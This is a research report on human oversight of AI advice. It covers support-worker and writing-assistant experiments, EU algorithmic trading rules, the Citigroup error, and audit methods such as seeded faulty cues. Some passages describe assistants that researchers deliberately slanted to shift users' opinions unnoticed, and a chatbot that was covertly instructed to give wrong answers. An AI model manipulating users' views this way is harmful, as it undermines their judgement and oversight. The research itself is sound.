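The software sometimes failed, which let the researchers see what people could do without it. During outages, workers still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they got the system. When it was working, the improvement was 10 to 15 percent. The outage figures are noisy because failures were rare and may have coincided with unusual problems.

Workers' improvement during outages depended on how long they had used the system. Those who lost it after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely improved, and those who usually ignored them gained nothing even after long access.

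This suggests that people learned from the replies they sent, perhaps because they saw how customers reacted. Following most suggestions did not necessarily make workers dependent on them. This is good for oversight, since someone who can do the job alone has an alternative when a suggestion looks wrong. But the outage data measure only how long chats took, so they don't show whether the answers were right. They also don't show whether the same workers would have noticed a wrong suggestion while the system was running, because a plausible mistake is harder to notice than an outage.

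### Sending a suggestion with one click

A more recent study, a randomised trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, had less favourable results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of them an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it.

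Workers used a suggestion in 21.5 percent of chats. About 18 percent of workers never used the assistant, while 6 percent used it in every chat. When workers used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about three times as often as they edited it. Over the four weeks, unedited use rose steadily and edited use stayed about the same. Workers may have had good reason to trust the suggestions, or they may have skipped editing just because sending takes one click and editing takes several.

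Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9 percent and raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back within three days with the same problem.

As in the American study, weaker workers gained most. When the top 20% of workers by earlier ratings used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers returned with the same problem. They also spent longer away from each chat, handling other customers. Ni and colleagues think the assistant probably disrupted how these workers juggled several conversations, but they don't claim to have proven it.

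In the trial, customers whose support worker used the assistant also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes". This saves everyone time if the assistant's diagnosis is right, but if it's wrong, the worker has less information to help them notice the mistake. A customer who is answering yes-or-no questions may never send the photograph that would have shown it.

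### The missing experiment on spoken coaching

All of these people read their advice on a screen. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which an AI coached someone by voice during a negotiation. Neither the earpiece study by Chen and colleagues nor the rental experiment in *From Overload to Convergence* shows how a person handles a spoken price cue while a human counterpart waits.

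Research on AI coaching for negotiators has also looked at preparation. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), people prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. They used ordinary ChatGPT, a written handbook, or Trucey, a coaching program based on negotiation theory that gave the same advice as the handbook. Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Mediated Negotiation* that the 267 participants found the handbook more usable than either AI program and felt more empowered by it. Duddu and colleagues think a conversation forced people through the material in a fixed order when they wanted to move back and forth. People wearing an earpiece have even less control over the order, since they can't skim ahead or reread a cue. But someone already on a call has different needs from someone preparing for one, so we can infer little from this result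 about whether spoken cues would help.

### When the wording changes the speaker's mind

A person can't judge later cues independently if earlier ones have already changed what they think. Experiments with writing assistants show that suggestions can change people's views in this way. Because the researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose, these experiments also come closest to testing whether people notice bad advice.

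For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that the researchers set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in the posts, as assessed by independent judges, and the writers' own views, as measured in a survey afterwards.

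Two later experiments with 2,582 people found the same effect on other social issues. beSpacific's summary, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, says that people who received biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. According to Scientific American, most did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. An employer could not rely on a notice saying "AI suggestions may be wrong" to protect its staff's judgement.

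People also let an AI speak for them with little correction. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI wrote paragraphs expressing those views. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways. For some paragraphs, the AI had only the person's agreement score from 0 to 100, so it had to invent the reasons. Even so, people edited fewer than 30 percent of these.

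One reason may be that people check less once the first few suggestions turn out well. A participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, read each suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then began accepting them "without reading the entire sentence". The habit can form within minutes, but only two participants described this change, so how common it is remains unclear.

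These experiments used typed text about public issues. A cue like "Offer 120" contains no argument, so it may do less to change someone's mind, and a supplier who pushes back gives the opposing arguments. Sales claims seem riskier because a salesperson who repeats "this plan suits a family like yours" in call after call could come to believe it, and would then see no reason to refuse the cue. In price negotiations, a manager who wrote down a target before the call could at least check whether their idea of a good deal had changed.

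### What faster, better or compulsory cues could change

People often refuse advice when it is optional and comes slowly enough that they can act without it, but slowness alone doesn't make them refuse. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web address. After each pair had agreed, an AI interviewed both sides in private and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Pairs adopted 87 percent of these proposals. Yang and Nyarko infer that the AI regularly found improvements. It may have, but the proposals were also unusually safe, because the existing deal stayed in place if either side refused and the AI rarely changed the price. By contrast, a negotiator who follows a bad price cue during a call may be unable to take the offer back.

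People would probably use live advice more if it came faster. Zhu and colleagues believe that the ten-second delay discouraged players from using the Advisor and the Coach, because people short of time preferred to act alone. The support workers at Alibaba likewise used their assistant less when they had more chats open. Consulting the AI took effort in both cases, but an earpiece delivers the cue whether or not the wearer asks for it, and repeating the cue may be easier than thinking of something else. Time pressure could therefore increase the use of advice in the ear, even though it reduced the use of advice on a screen. But fast cues might also produce hesitation, since airline crews, who have seconds to obey a spoken command, often respond late or too weakly. An experiment could test the effect of speed by giving negotiators the same cues after one second and after ten.

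People would have good reason to refuse better cues less often. The studies used models far behind those on sale in late 2026, and some refusals were surely sensible responses to poor advice. As in chess, overriding an adviser that is nearly always right does more harm than overriding a mediocre one. But people who seldom refused would lose the habit of looking for mistakes, and could miss the rare ones that remained. The American support workers followed more suggestions each month even where quality suffered, which suggests that acceptance can rise even when the advice does not improve.

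None of these studies tested compulsory cues, which would make the largest difference to human oversight. People mostly exercised control by choosing whether to use a suggestion, and they seldom changed the ones they used. Advisor users sent about 71 percent of the recommended offers unchanged, and Alibaba's workers left about three-quarters of the suggestions they used unedited. An employer who requires staff to use every cue removes the choice that produced most of the refusals, and there is little sign that careful editing would replace it. Zhu and colleagues propose letting the AI act unless the person vetoes the move within a set time, so the person can still refuse but acceptance is the default.

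Requiring staff to follow the cues would also make their acceptance rate much less informative. If support workers who used to follow 38 percent of suggestions now follow 95 percent, the suggestions may have improved, or the workers may be afraid of a bad score.

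## Trading on an algorithm's signals

When a trader acts on a computer's suggestion, the EU rules that apply depend on whether the trader or the computer set the terms of the order. Regulators have therefore had to define how much a person must contribute before the computer's part no longer affects which rules apply. How much the trader can check depends on how much of the order the software has already filled in.

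### One order, three arrangements

Suppose that shares in a manufacturer trade at €50, and a firm's software calculates that they are cheap compared with those of its competitors.

The software might only send a status cue, which is an alert such as "cheap against its sector". The trader still has to choose whether to buy, how many shares, at what price and when, and can look into why the price is low. If the company issued a profit warning two minutes ago and the software missed it, the trader has a good chance of finding out. A mistaken alert can lead to a bad purchase but not, by itself, to an enormous one, because the trader picks the size. The trader is less protected when the software fails to send an alert, and may stop looking at shares it doesn't mention.

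The software might instead draft the whole order: "Buy 20,000 at up to €50.10, now." Before typing this in or clicking to approve it, the trader can check whether 20,000 shares is a normal amount for this company, whether €50.10 is close to the market price, and whether the firm already owns too many shares. These checks catch clear mistakes. They don't show whether 12,000 shares would have been better, because that depends on a calculation the trader can't see. A trader who would have entered 12,000 or 40,000 just as readily is only passing on the software's decision.

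The software can also send the order itself. The trader sees the order only once it is on its way to the market, and can then cancel whatever hasn't traded yet or switch the software off. Only limits set beforehand can control what happens in the first few seconds.

Traders have an advantage over the purchasing manager with an earpiece because nobody is waiting for them to speak. If they distrust a suggestion, they can usually do nothing and lose only the profit they might have made. They don't have that option when they have to trade, for example to offset a risk the firm has just taken on for a client.

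### How EU rules draw the line

The EU's main law on securities trading, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue, confirm them, or process them without setting any parameter.

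The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has interpreted this definition several times. In *Algorithmic trading* (2017), ESMA said that algorithms which only inform a trader of an opportunity fall outside the definition, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. The alert about cheap shares is therefore not algorithmic trading if the trader places a simple order by hand. But in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), ESMA said that software which automatically splits an order into smaller ones does count, so a trader who personally makes every decision about a purchase but uses such software to carry it out is doing algorithmic trading.

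Orders drafted by an algorithm can count as algorithmic trading even if a trader approves each one, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (26 February 2026). Drafted orders had been more open to argument, because a firm could say that approving every order was human intervention. The briefing states that a trader's authorisation "does not negate the fact that a computer algorithm has determined individual parameters". On this reading, human intervention takes a trade outside the definition only if people determine all the parameters. The briefing is guidance for national regulators and does not bind firms.

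Like the idea of a relay, ESMA's approach looks beyond who presses the button. But it depends on who set the numbers in the order, whereas data protection tests depend on whether the human review was meaningful. If software drafts the orders, ESMA would classify a careful trader and a careless one in the same way. That is sensible for a market regulator, since an order for far too many shares disrupts trading however long the trader thought about it. But a firm's legal classification therefore doesn't show whether its traders oversee the software.

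Alerts are harder to classify. ESMA counts "whether to initiate the order" as a parameter, and a trader who buys after every alert has in effect left that choice to the software, even though the alert is nominally only information. The false fire message was also nominally information, but it led every pilot who received it to shut down an engine.

Responsibility is also unclear when the signal comes from another company. ESMA says that if one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm must comply with the rules on algorithmic trading. The law firm CMS says in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that it is unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant it only for outsourced trading.

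ESMA notes that the EU AI Act's high-risk uses currently exclude AI-based algorithmic trading, so the human oversight that Article 14 requires would not apply to these systems even after the article takes effect.

### What the testing exemption assumes

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed rules for firms that trade algorithmically. It contains an exemption for algorithms whose orders people execute by hand. Recital 6, in the explanatory introduction, says the testing requirements should exclude only "pure investment decision algorithms" of this kind. Article 5(6), the binding provision, limits the main requirements to algorithms "leading to order execution".

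A firm can deploy an exempt algorithm without a designated person's approval. It also doesn't have to follow the Article 5 requirements for methods that ensure the algorithm won't behave in unintended ways, will keep working in stressed markets and can be switched off when necessary. But the article's exemption is narrower than the recital suggests, because the firm must still establish a method for developing and testing the algorithm, and record who changed the software and who approved the change. Separate articles, which contain no such exemption, require limits on the price, value and number of orders, a yearly validation, and the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders at once.

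The exemption supports ESMA's reading of the definition, because an algorithm would not need an exemption from some of the rules if none of them applied when a person executes the trades.

It covers the drafted order only if the trader executes it manually. A trader who approves "Buy 20,000" and passes it to software that splits up the order is using an execution algorithm again. This matters more now that some market participants, according to ESMA, use generative AI and other advanced models to produce signals that conventional trading software turns into orders, often with no person in between.

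The Commission justifies the exemption by citing the effect an algorithm may have on the orderly functioning of the market. It is presumably relying partly on the assumption that human speed limits how fast a fault can spread. This is reasonable for the number of orders, but a person can enter a very large order as quickly as a small one.

The exemption also leaves the trader to catch some of the faults that testing would have found. They may well notice a drafted order for 20 million shares instead of 20,000. They are much less likely to notice that a model has begun to misjudge prices in a falling market, because each order will look ordinary. A test could reveal that fault in a simulated crash before anyone relies on the algorithm, whereas the trader would first encounter it in a real one. If the trader simply passes on the algorithm's orders, mistakes reach the market almost as they would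 from an automated system, but the algorithm has had less testing.

The exemption can still be a reasonable rule, because its purpose is to protect markets, and manual trading on a bad model may mostly harm the firm that uses it. But a firm shouldn't treat the exemption as evidence that its traders would catch a faulty order.

### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar order

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business made an error that shows how much a person can miss even when the numbers are absurd. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which both supervise the business, described it in separate notices. The case is evidence about checks and warnings rather than trust in advice, because no algorithm suggested the trade. The same checks would have to catch a wrong trade size that came from software.

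The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset a risk that a client's trade had left with the firm. The spreadsheet tool for working out such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 on 2 May, a UK bank holiday, the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars, which created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

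The trader did check the size. One field on the screen should have shown the basket's value, but its data feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus one, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and continued, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The list mixed warnings from soft blocks, which hold up an order until the trader dismisses the warning, with warnings from hard blocks, which stop the order and which the trader cannot override. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard-block warnings, which leaves 646 soft ones. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and overrode all 646 at once without reading the whole list.

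One of the soft blocks should have warned that the basket exceeded $100 million in total. Because of the missing data, it displayed only that the total "cannot be found". Poor design explains much of the failure, but a final confirmation box correctly showed the value of what remained after the hard blocks. The figure was wildly implausible, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA gives these figures for what happened to the basket:

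| Event | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The electronic trading system refused more | 7 | $7 billion |
| The system accepted the rest for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further controls suspended orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

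The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which is partly why the final figure is so much smaller than the others. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two teams were supposed to be watching. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, its members phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. They did not at first connect the fall to Citigroup. The other team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

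The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 when they looked at a separate risk system. They expected it to show a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising shares, but it showed a growing bet of $800 million on falling ones. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10. As in the failed check at the start, they had compared a number on the screen with one they had in mind, but this check worked because the number on the screen was right.

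### Why the hard blocks let so much through

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket without relying on anyone's attention. The rest passed because the blocks applied to each stock separately. The main limit was $2 billion per stock, and the 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on a basket's total value since 2013, and that limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA says that a similar limit in London would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added such a limit 11 days after the incident and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

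Hard blocks also become outdated. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The 5 percent threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. Both regulators accepted that the trader had made the original mistake, but they penalised the firm for its weak controls. This is roughly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failure.

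ESMA's 2026 briefing requires hard blocks for algorithmic trading and strongly recommends soft ones. ESMA doesn't consider a control a hard block if a trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order, and limits should apply to the whole order as well as to its parts. ESMA still expects firms that don't trade algorithmically to have some controls against mistaken orders, such as maximum order values and, where relevant, warnings about old data.

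ESMA recommends that traders should have to do something active to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. This is better than a single click, but how much it helps depends on which details the trader has to re-enter. The Citigroup trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong field a second time. Asking for the basket's total value in dollars would have been more useful, because the system could have compared the answer with its own figure if its data feed was working.

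A hard block can enforce only a rule that someone thought of beforehand. It would let through an order for a sensible number of shares in the wrong company. In the supplier negotiation, a hard limit of 125 would not stop the manager from offering 120 to someone who had asked for 114. Coaching software also can't stop the manager from making an offer aloud, though it can withhold the cue, and the company's purchasing system can refuse to issue the order afterwards.

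### How investors use algorithmic advice

A trader with a drafted order has to judge how far to trust it, and experiments with investors suggest that people are poor at this. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026), Hanaki, Mao and colleagues showed people a year of prices for an unnamed American stock and gave them 40 seconds to forecast its price 30 days later. Participants could then bid for advice before making a final forecast. The advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or students, depending on the participant's group.

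People bid most for the algorithm's forecasts and relied on them as heavily as on the analysts', although the algorithm's advice was the worst of the three in the first experiment. In a second experiment, participants received more frequent and detailed feedback on the quality of the advice and what they had gained from it, but still overpaid. Hanaki and colleagues found that people adjusted their bids mainly when their forecasts became more accurate, largely regardless of whether the improvement was worth the price. Showing traders a signal's track record may therefore not be enough to make them trust it the right amount.

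People may do better when they also decide how to use the software. In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) let participants in an experimental market choose and control trading robots while also trading by hand. Participants who combined the two earned more than participants did in markets with only manual trading. They may have been better traders to begin with, so the result doesn't prove that human intervention improved the robots' decisions. When robots were available, prices strayed from fair value as much as with manual trading alone, and sudden crashes and surges were more common early on.

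A person's involvement can also change how much other people trust the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large savings bank. The experiment involved 137 customers investing in personal loans, according to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work. Some customers received advice from an AI alone, while others received AI advice through a banker who acted as gatekeeper. Customers followed the advice more closely when it came through the banker, and the banker's involvement did not necessarily make it worse.

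Yang and colleagues found that customers' beliefs about the quality of the advice could not explain this. Human involvement made the advice more emotionally appealing. A banker who approved everything the AI produced might have the same effect, in which case nominal oversight would make customers less cautious without making them safer.

None of these results shows how closely an individual's choices follow the software's. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer by randomly assigning people different advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person chose a portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the choice. Half saw an aggressive recommendation and half a conservative one, both produced by AI models from the same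 product information.

The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1, then subtracted the conservative group's average final position from the aggressive group's. The difference would have been 1 if everyone had copied the AI and about 0 if everyone had ignored it. It was 0.37. As a group, the participants did not simply copy the AI, but 37 percent of an arbitrary difference between two AI models ended up in their portfolios.

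Most people changed their portfolios a little instead of copying the AI or ignoring it. After seeing the recommendation, 81 percent revised their portfolios, and 95 percent of those moved towards the AI, on average by about half the suggested distance. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk, but the type of advice had no detectable effect on their expected return for the risk they took. Half of the participants saw a short explanation of the recommendation, which made no detectable difference to how far they followed it. Adding a sentence of reasoning to a drafted order may likewise have little effect on how a trader responds.

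The participants were pension savers, not professional traders, and they chose their own portfolios before seeing the AI's. Choosing first probably helped them keep part of their original judgement. A trader who sees "Buy 20,000" on a screen may not have their own number to compare it with.

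## Measuring a person's control from records of cues and actions

A trading firm logged 400 orders that software drafted for one trader, who approved 393 and rejected or changed the other seven. An auditor has to work out whether the trader controlled the trading, but the logs fit two explanations. The trader may have decided what to buy before reading each draft, and agreed with 393 of them because the software is good. Or the trader may have approved whatever appeared, apart from seven orders rejected or changed on a whim. In both cases, the firm would log each approved order the same way, as a draft, a click and a trade.

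In 2019 the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with it nearly every time, so routine agreement alone isn't suspicious. The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, takes a stricter line in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It treats a decision as in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Applying that test requires knowing why the person accepted the output, which logs don't record.

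### A formal definition of a relay

A test of behaviour is possible if the auditor defines a relay precisely. Let *C* be the cue and *A* the person's action. Let *I* be the person's own information, meaning everything they know or have concluded apart from the cue, such as the price they heard or the limit they set that morning. The person is a relay if

P(*A* | do(*C*), *I*) = P(*A* | do(*C*))

and if *A* changes when *C* does. The notation do(*C*) means that someone sets the cue deliberately, instead of waiting for the software to produce one. In words, once the cue is fixed, the person's own information makes no difference to what they do. The second condition excludes someone who says "120" on every call whatever the earpiece suggests.

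By this definition, a trader who rejects one order in 50 at random is still a relay, because the rejections don't depend on anything the trader knows. A person can also be a relay for only some cues. For example, the trader might follow the software's order sizes without checking them but think hard about which companies to buy.

An auditor can't tell from ordinary logs whether someone meets the definition, because the cue and the person's information usually agree. If a share is cheap, the software drafts a purchase and a competent trader wants to buy. The definition concerns what happens when the two conflict, and the log contains hardly any such cases. More entries of the same kind would not help. Faults such as a misheard price occasionally create conflicts, but the auditor mostly hears about the ones somebody caught. To get a fair sample, someone has to change or withhold cues on purpose.

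### What untouched logs can reveal

The override rate, or the share of cues the person rejected or changed, is the easiest figure to calculate. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance for auditing AI, tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as a change, so that merely rewording a cue isn't logged as an override.

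The right override rate depends on how many cues were wrong. Seven overrides in 400 cues are too many if every cue was sound and too few if 40 were wrong. A low rate can also reflect managers' instructions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this, according to the EDPS.

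*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) refines the same figure by measuring the human share of an outcome as H(*A* | *C*)/H(*A*), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the proportion of the uncertainty about the action *A* that remains once the cue *C* is known. It is zero if the cue fully determines the action and one if the two are unrelated. If half of the 400 cues are "buy" and half are "don't buy", and the seven overrides are spread evenly between them, the trader's share is about 0.13.

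A trader who picked seven cues at random and did the opposite would also score 0.13. An expert who always reached the same conclusion as the software without looking at it would score zero. This is consistent with Douer and Meyer's aim of counting only the human's unique contribution, but it means that a low score can't show that someone is merely relaying the software's cues. Their model also assumes that behaviour stays stable over time, which is doubtful if people grow less careful as they get used to a system.

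A better use of existing records is to check whether the person's decisions contain information that the algorithm lacked. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this. The auditor pairs cases in which the algorithm had nearly identical inputs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the person's two decisions. The auditor then recalculates how well the decisions fit the outcomes, and repeats the swapping and recalculation many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled sets, the person probably knew something that was missing from the inputs.

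Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who had to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions contained extra information, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate. A person can therefore contribute useful information even when their decisions are less accurate overall.

The test has little usable data when people rarely disagree with the software. Swapping two approvals changes nothing, so a trader with seven overrides provides at most seven useful pairs, and one with none can't be tested. The auditor also needs to know how each rejected order would have turned out. Market prices give a fair estimate for a small trade, but nobody knows how a supplier would have answered an offer the manager never made. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions may themselves affect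 how students do. In that setting, a positive result is necessary for well-targeted advice but doesn't prove it, because an action can predict an outcome by causing it.

Logs with precise timestamps also let the auditor compare the time between cue and action with the time a check would take. If it takes four seconds to look up how many shares the firm already holds, a trader who approves a drafted order after one second didn't look it up in response to that draft, though they may have known the number already. A long gap doesn't show that the trader thought about the order, since they may have been on the phone, and staff who learn that the auditor wants to see five seconds can wait that long. Comparing the same person's response times for sound and faulty cues is more useful. Someone who takes longer over the faulty ones, even while approving them, has probably noticed something wrong.

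### Changing and withholding cues

The most direct test uses seeded wrong cues, which are deliberate faults introduced under safe conditions. The auditor decides in advance what the faults will be and what counts as catching one, then mixes the faulty cues at random with ordinary ones. The auditor measures the share of wrong cues the person catches, called the detection rate, and the share of sound cues they reject. This comes closest to testing the definition of a relay, because the auditor makes the cue conflict with what the person knows. The test's main weakness is that it covers only faults that somebody thought of. Gradual errors in a model's assessment of a falling market, for example, are harder to imitate than a swapped digit.

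Withholding cues shows what the person would do alone. The software hides a random selection of its drafts, and the auditor checks how often the trader enters the same order unprompted. Suppose that the trader's orders match the drafts 98 percent of the time when they can see them. If 90 percent still match when the drafts are hidden, the software is changing only about eight orders in 100. If 30 percent match, it is changing 68. (The comparison works only for averages, since nobody can both see and not see the same draft.)

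A trader who matches the software 90 percent of the time unaided might still approve a bad draft. Withholding cues shows how much a person depends on the software in ordinary cases, but testing whether they would resist a wrong cue requires giving them one. A coached negotiator may take silence to mean that all is well, so the software may need to show that it is off, which makes the test safer but less like normal work.

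In a commit-first trial, the person records their own judgement before the cue arrives. The auditor can then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − own answer) / (cue − own answer)

If the purchasing manager writes down 110, hears "Offer 120" and offers 118, they have moved 8/10 of the way to the cue, so the weight is 0.8. A weight of zero means the manager ignored the cue, and one means they adopted it. Someone who only relays cues would score one every time, whatever they had written down.

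The formula is unreliable when the manager's first figure is close to the software's. If the manager writes 119, hears 120 and offers 121, the weight is 2, and if they write 120 it is undefined. An auditor should therefore set a minimum gap between the two figures before looking at the data. Averages can also mislead because someone who ignores half the cues and copies the rest scores 0.5, the same as someone who always moves halfway towards the software's figure. A high weight isn't a fault if the advice is good, so the useful comparison is again between sound cues and seeded ones. Committing to an answer first also changes behaviour. Players in the trading game run by Zhu and colleagues rarely changed a response they had already chosen, so these trials may make people look more independent than they are in ordinary work.

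Finally, the auditor can ask the person to explain a random selection of their actions, including some that followed seeded cues. The person does this soon after the session, before learning which cues were false. The auditor then compares each explanation with the recording. This catches invented reasons, like those of the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown. The comparison is weaker evidence when the recording supports the explanation, because the person may have thought of it only when asked.

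### Two traders with the same override rate

Suppose that the auditor seeds 20 wrong cues among the 400, and that the other 380 are sound. Two traders each override seven cues.

| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Cues overridden | 7 of 400 | 7 of 400 |
| Wrong cues caught | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Detection rate | 15% | 35% |
| 95% interval for the detection rate | 5 to 36% | 18 to 57% |
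| Sound cues rejected | 4 of 380 | 0 of 380 |
| Correct decisions in total | 379 | 387 |

Both traders have an override rate of 1.75 percent, although the second caught more than twice as many wrong cues and rejected no sound ones. Total accuracy is also misleading, because someone who approved every cue would make 380 correct decisions, one more than the first trader, without catching any errors.

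The auditor should not yet conclude that the second trader is better. The 95 percent Wilson intervals, which are the ranges of true detection rates that fit the data reasonably well, overlap widely. If the two traders were equally good at spotting errors, a split at least as uneven as three and seven would occur about 27 percent of the time.

The auditor would need about 73 seeded cues per trader to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 15 and 35 percent. If one cue in every 20 is seeded, each trader would have to receive 1,460 cues. Detecting a difference between 15 and 25 percent would take about 250 seeded cues per trader. Most firms will therefore find it more practical to measure a whole team. Thirty traders with 20 seeded cues each provide 600 results, enough to estimate how well the arrangement works even if the individual scores are too uncertain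 to use.

The next step is to estimate what the first trader contributes in normal work. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cues are wrong. At a detection rate of 15 percent, the trader stops three of these errors and misses 17. The trader also rejects sound cues at a rate of 4 in 380, or about ten of the 980. Assuming that rejecting a cue leaves the firm where it would have been without the cue, these overrides help on average only if a wrong cue does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a sound one does good. In trading that may well be true, so the trader could be improving the results. But if a firm relied on this trader to stop a ruinous order, the order would go through 17 times out of 20. The interval is wide, so the true number of errors stopped could be anywhere from one to seven.

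### Noticing errors and being willing to report them

People differ in how well they can tell wrong cues from sound ones (sensitivity) and in how much evidence they want before they object (response bias). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on uncertain evidence, separates the two. Simple accuracy mixes them, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the theory to study human oversight because they consider reliable error detection crucial to it.

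The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence of error from wrong cues and from sound ones. It is calculated by converting the detection rate and the false-rejection rate into positions on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. With a standard correction for the second trader's zero, d′ is about 1.3 for the first trader and 2.6 for the second. Their response biases are almost the same, so the first trader is about as willing to object as the second but worse at telling wrong cues from sound ones.

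If an employer tells the first trader to be more suspicious, only the trader's bias changes. To catch 35 percent of errors that way, the trader would have to reject roughly 45 of every 1,000 sound cues. Better information, more time or more practice could raise the trader's sensitivity, and the trader would then catch more errors without rejecting more sound cues.

The auditor can't tell from a low detection rate alone why people missed problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also uses signal detection, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time to look, and lapses of attention, motivation or training among the reasons people may miss a problem. To find the cause, the auditor could vary one of these factors, for example by giving the same traders more time on a random half of the orders.

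### What people did with faulty answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. The group without it also got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, so many participants who followed a faulty answer would have chosen it anyway.

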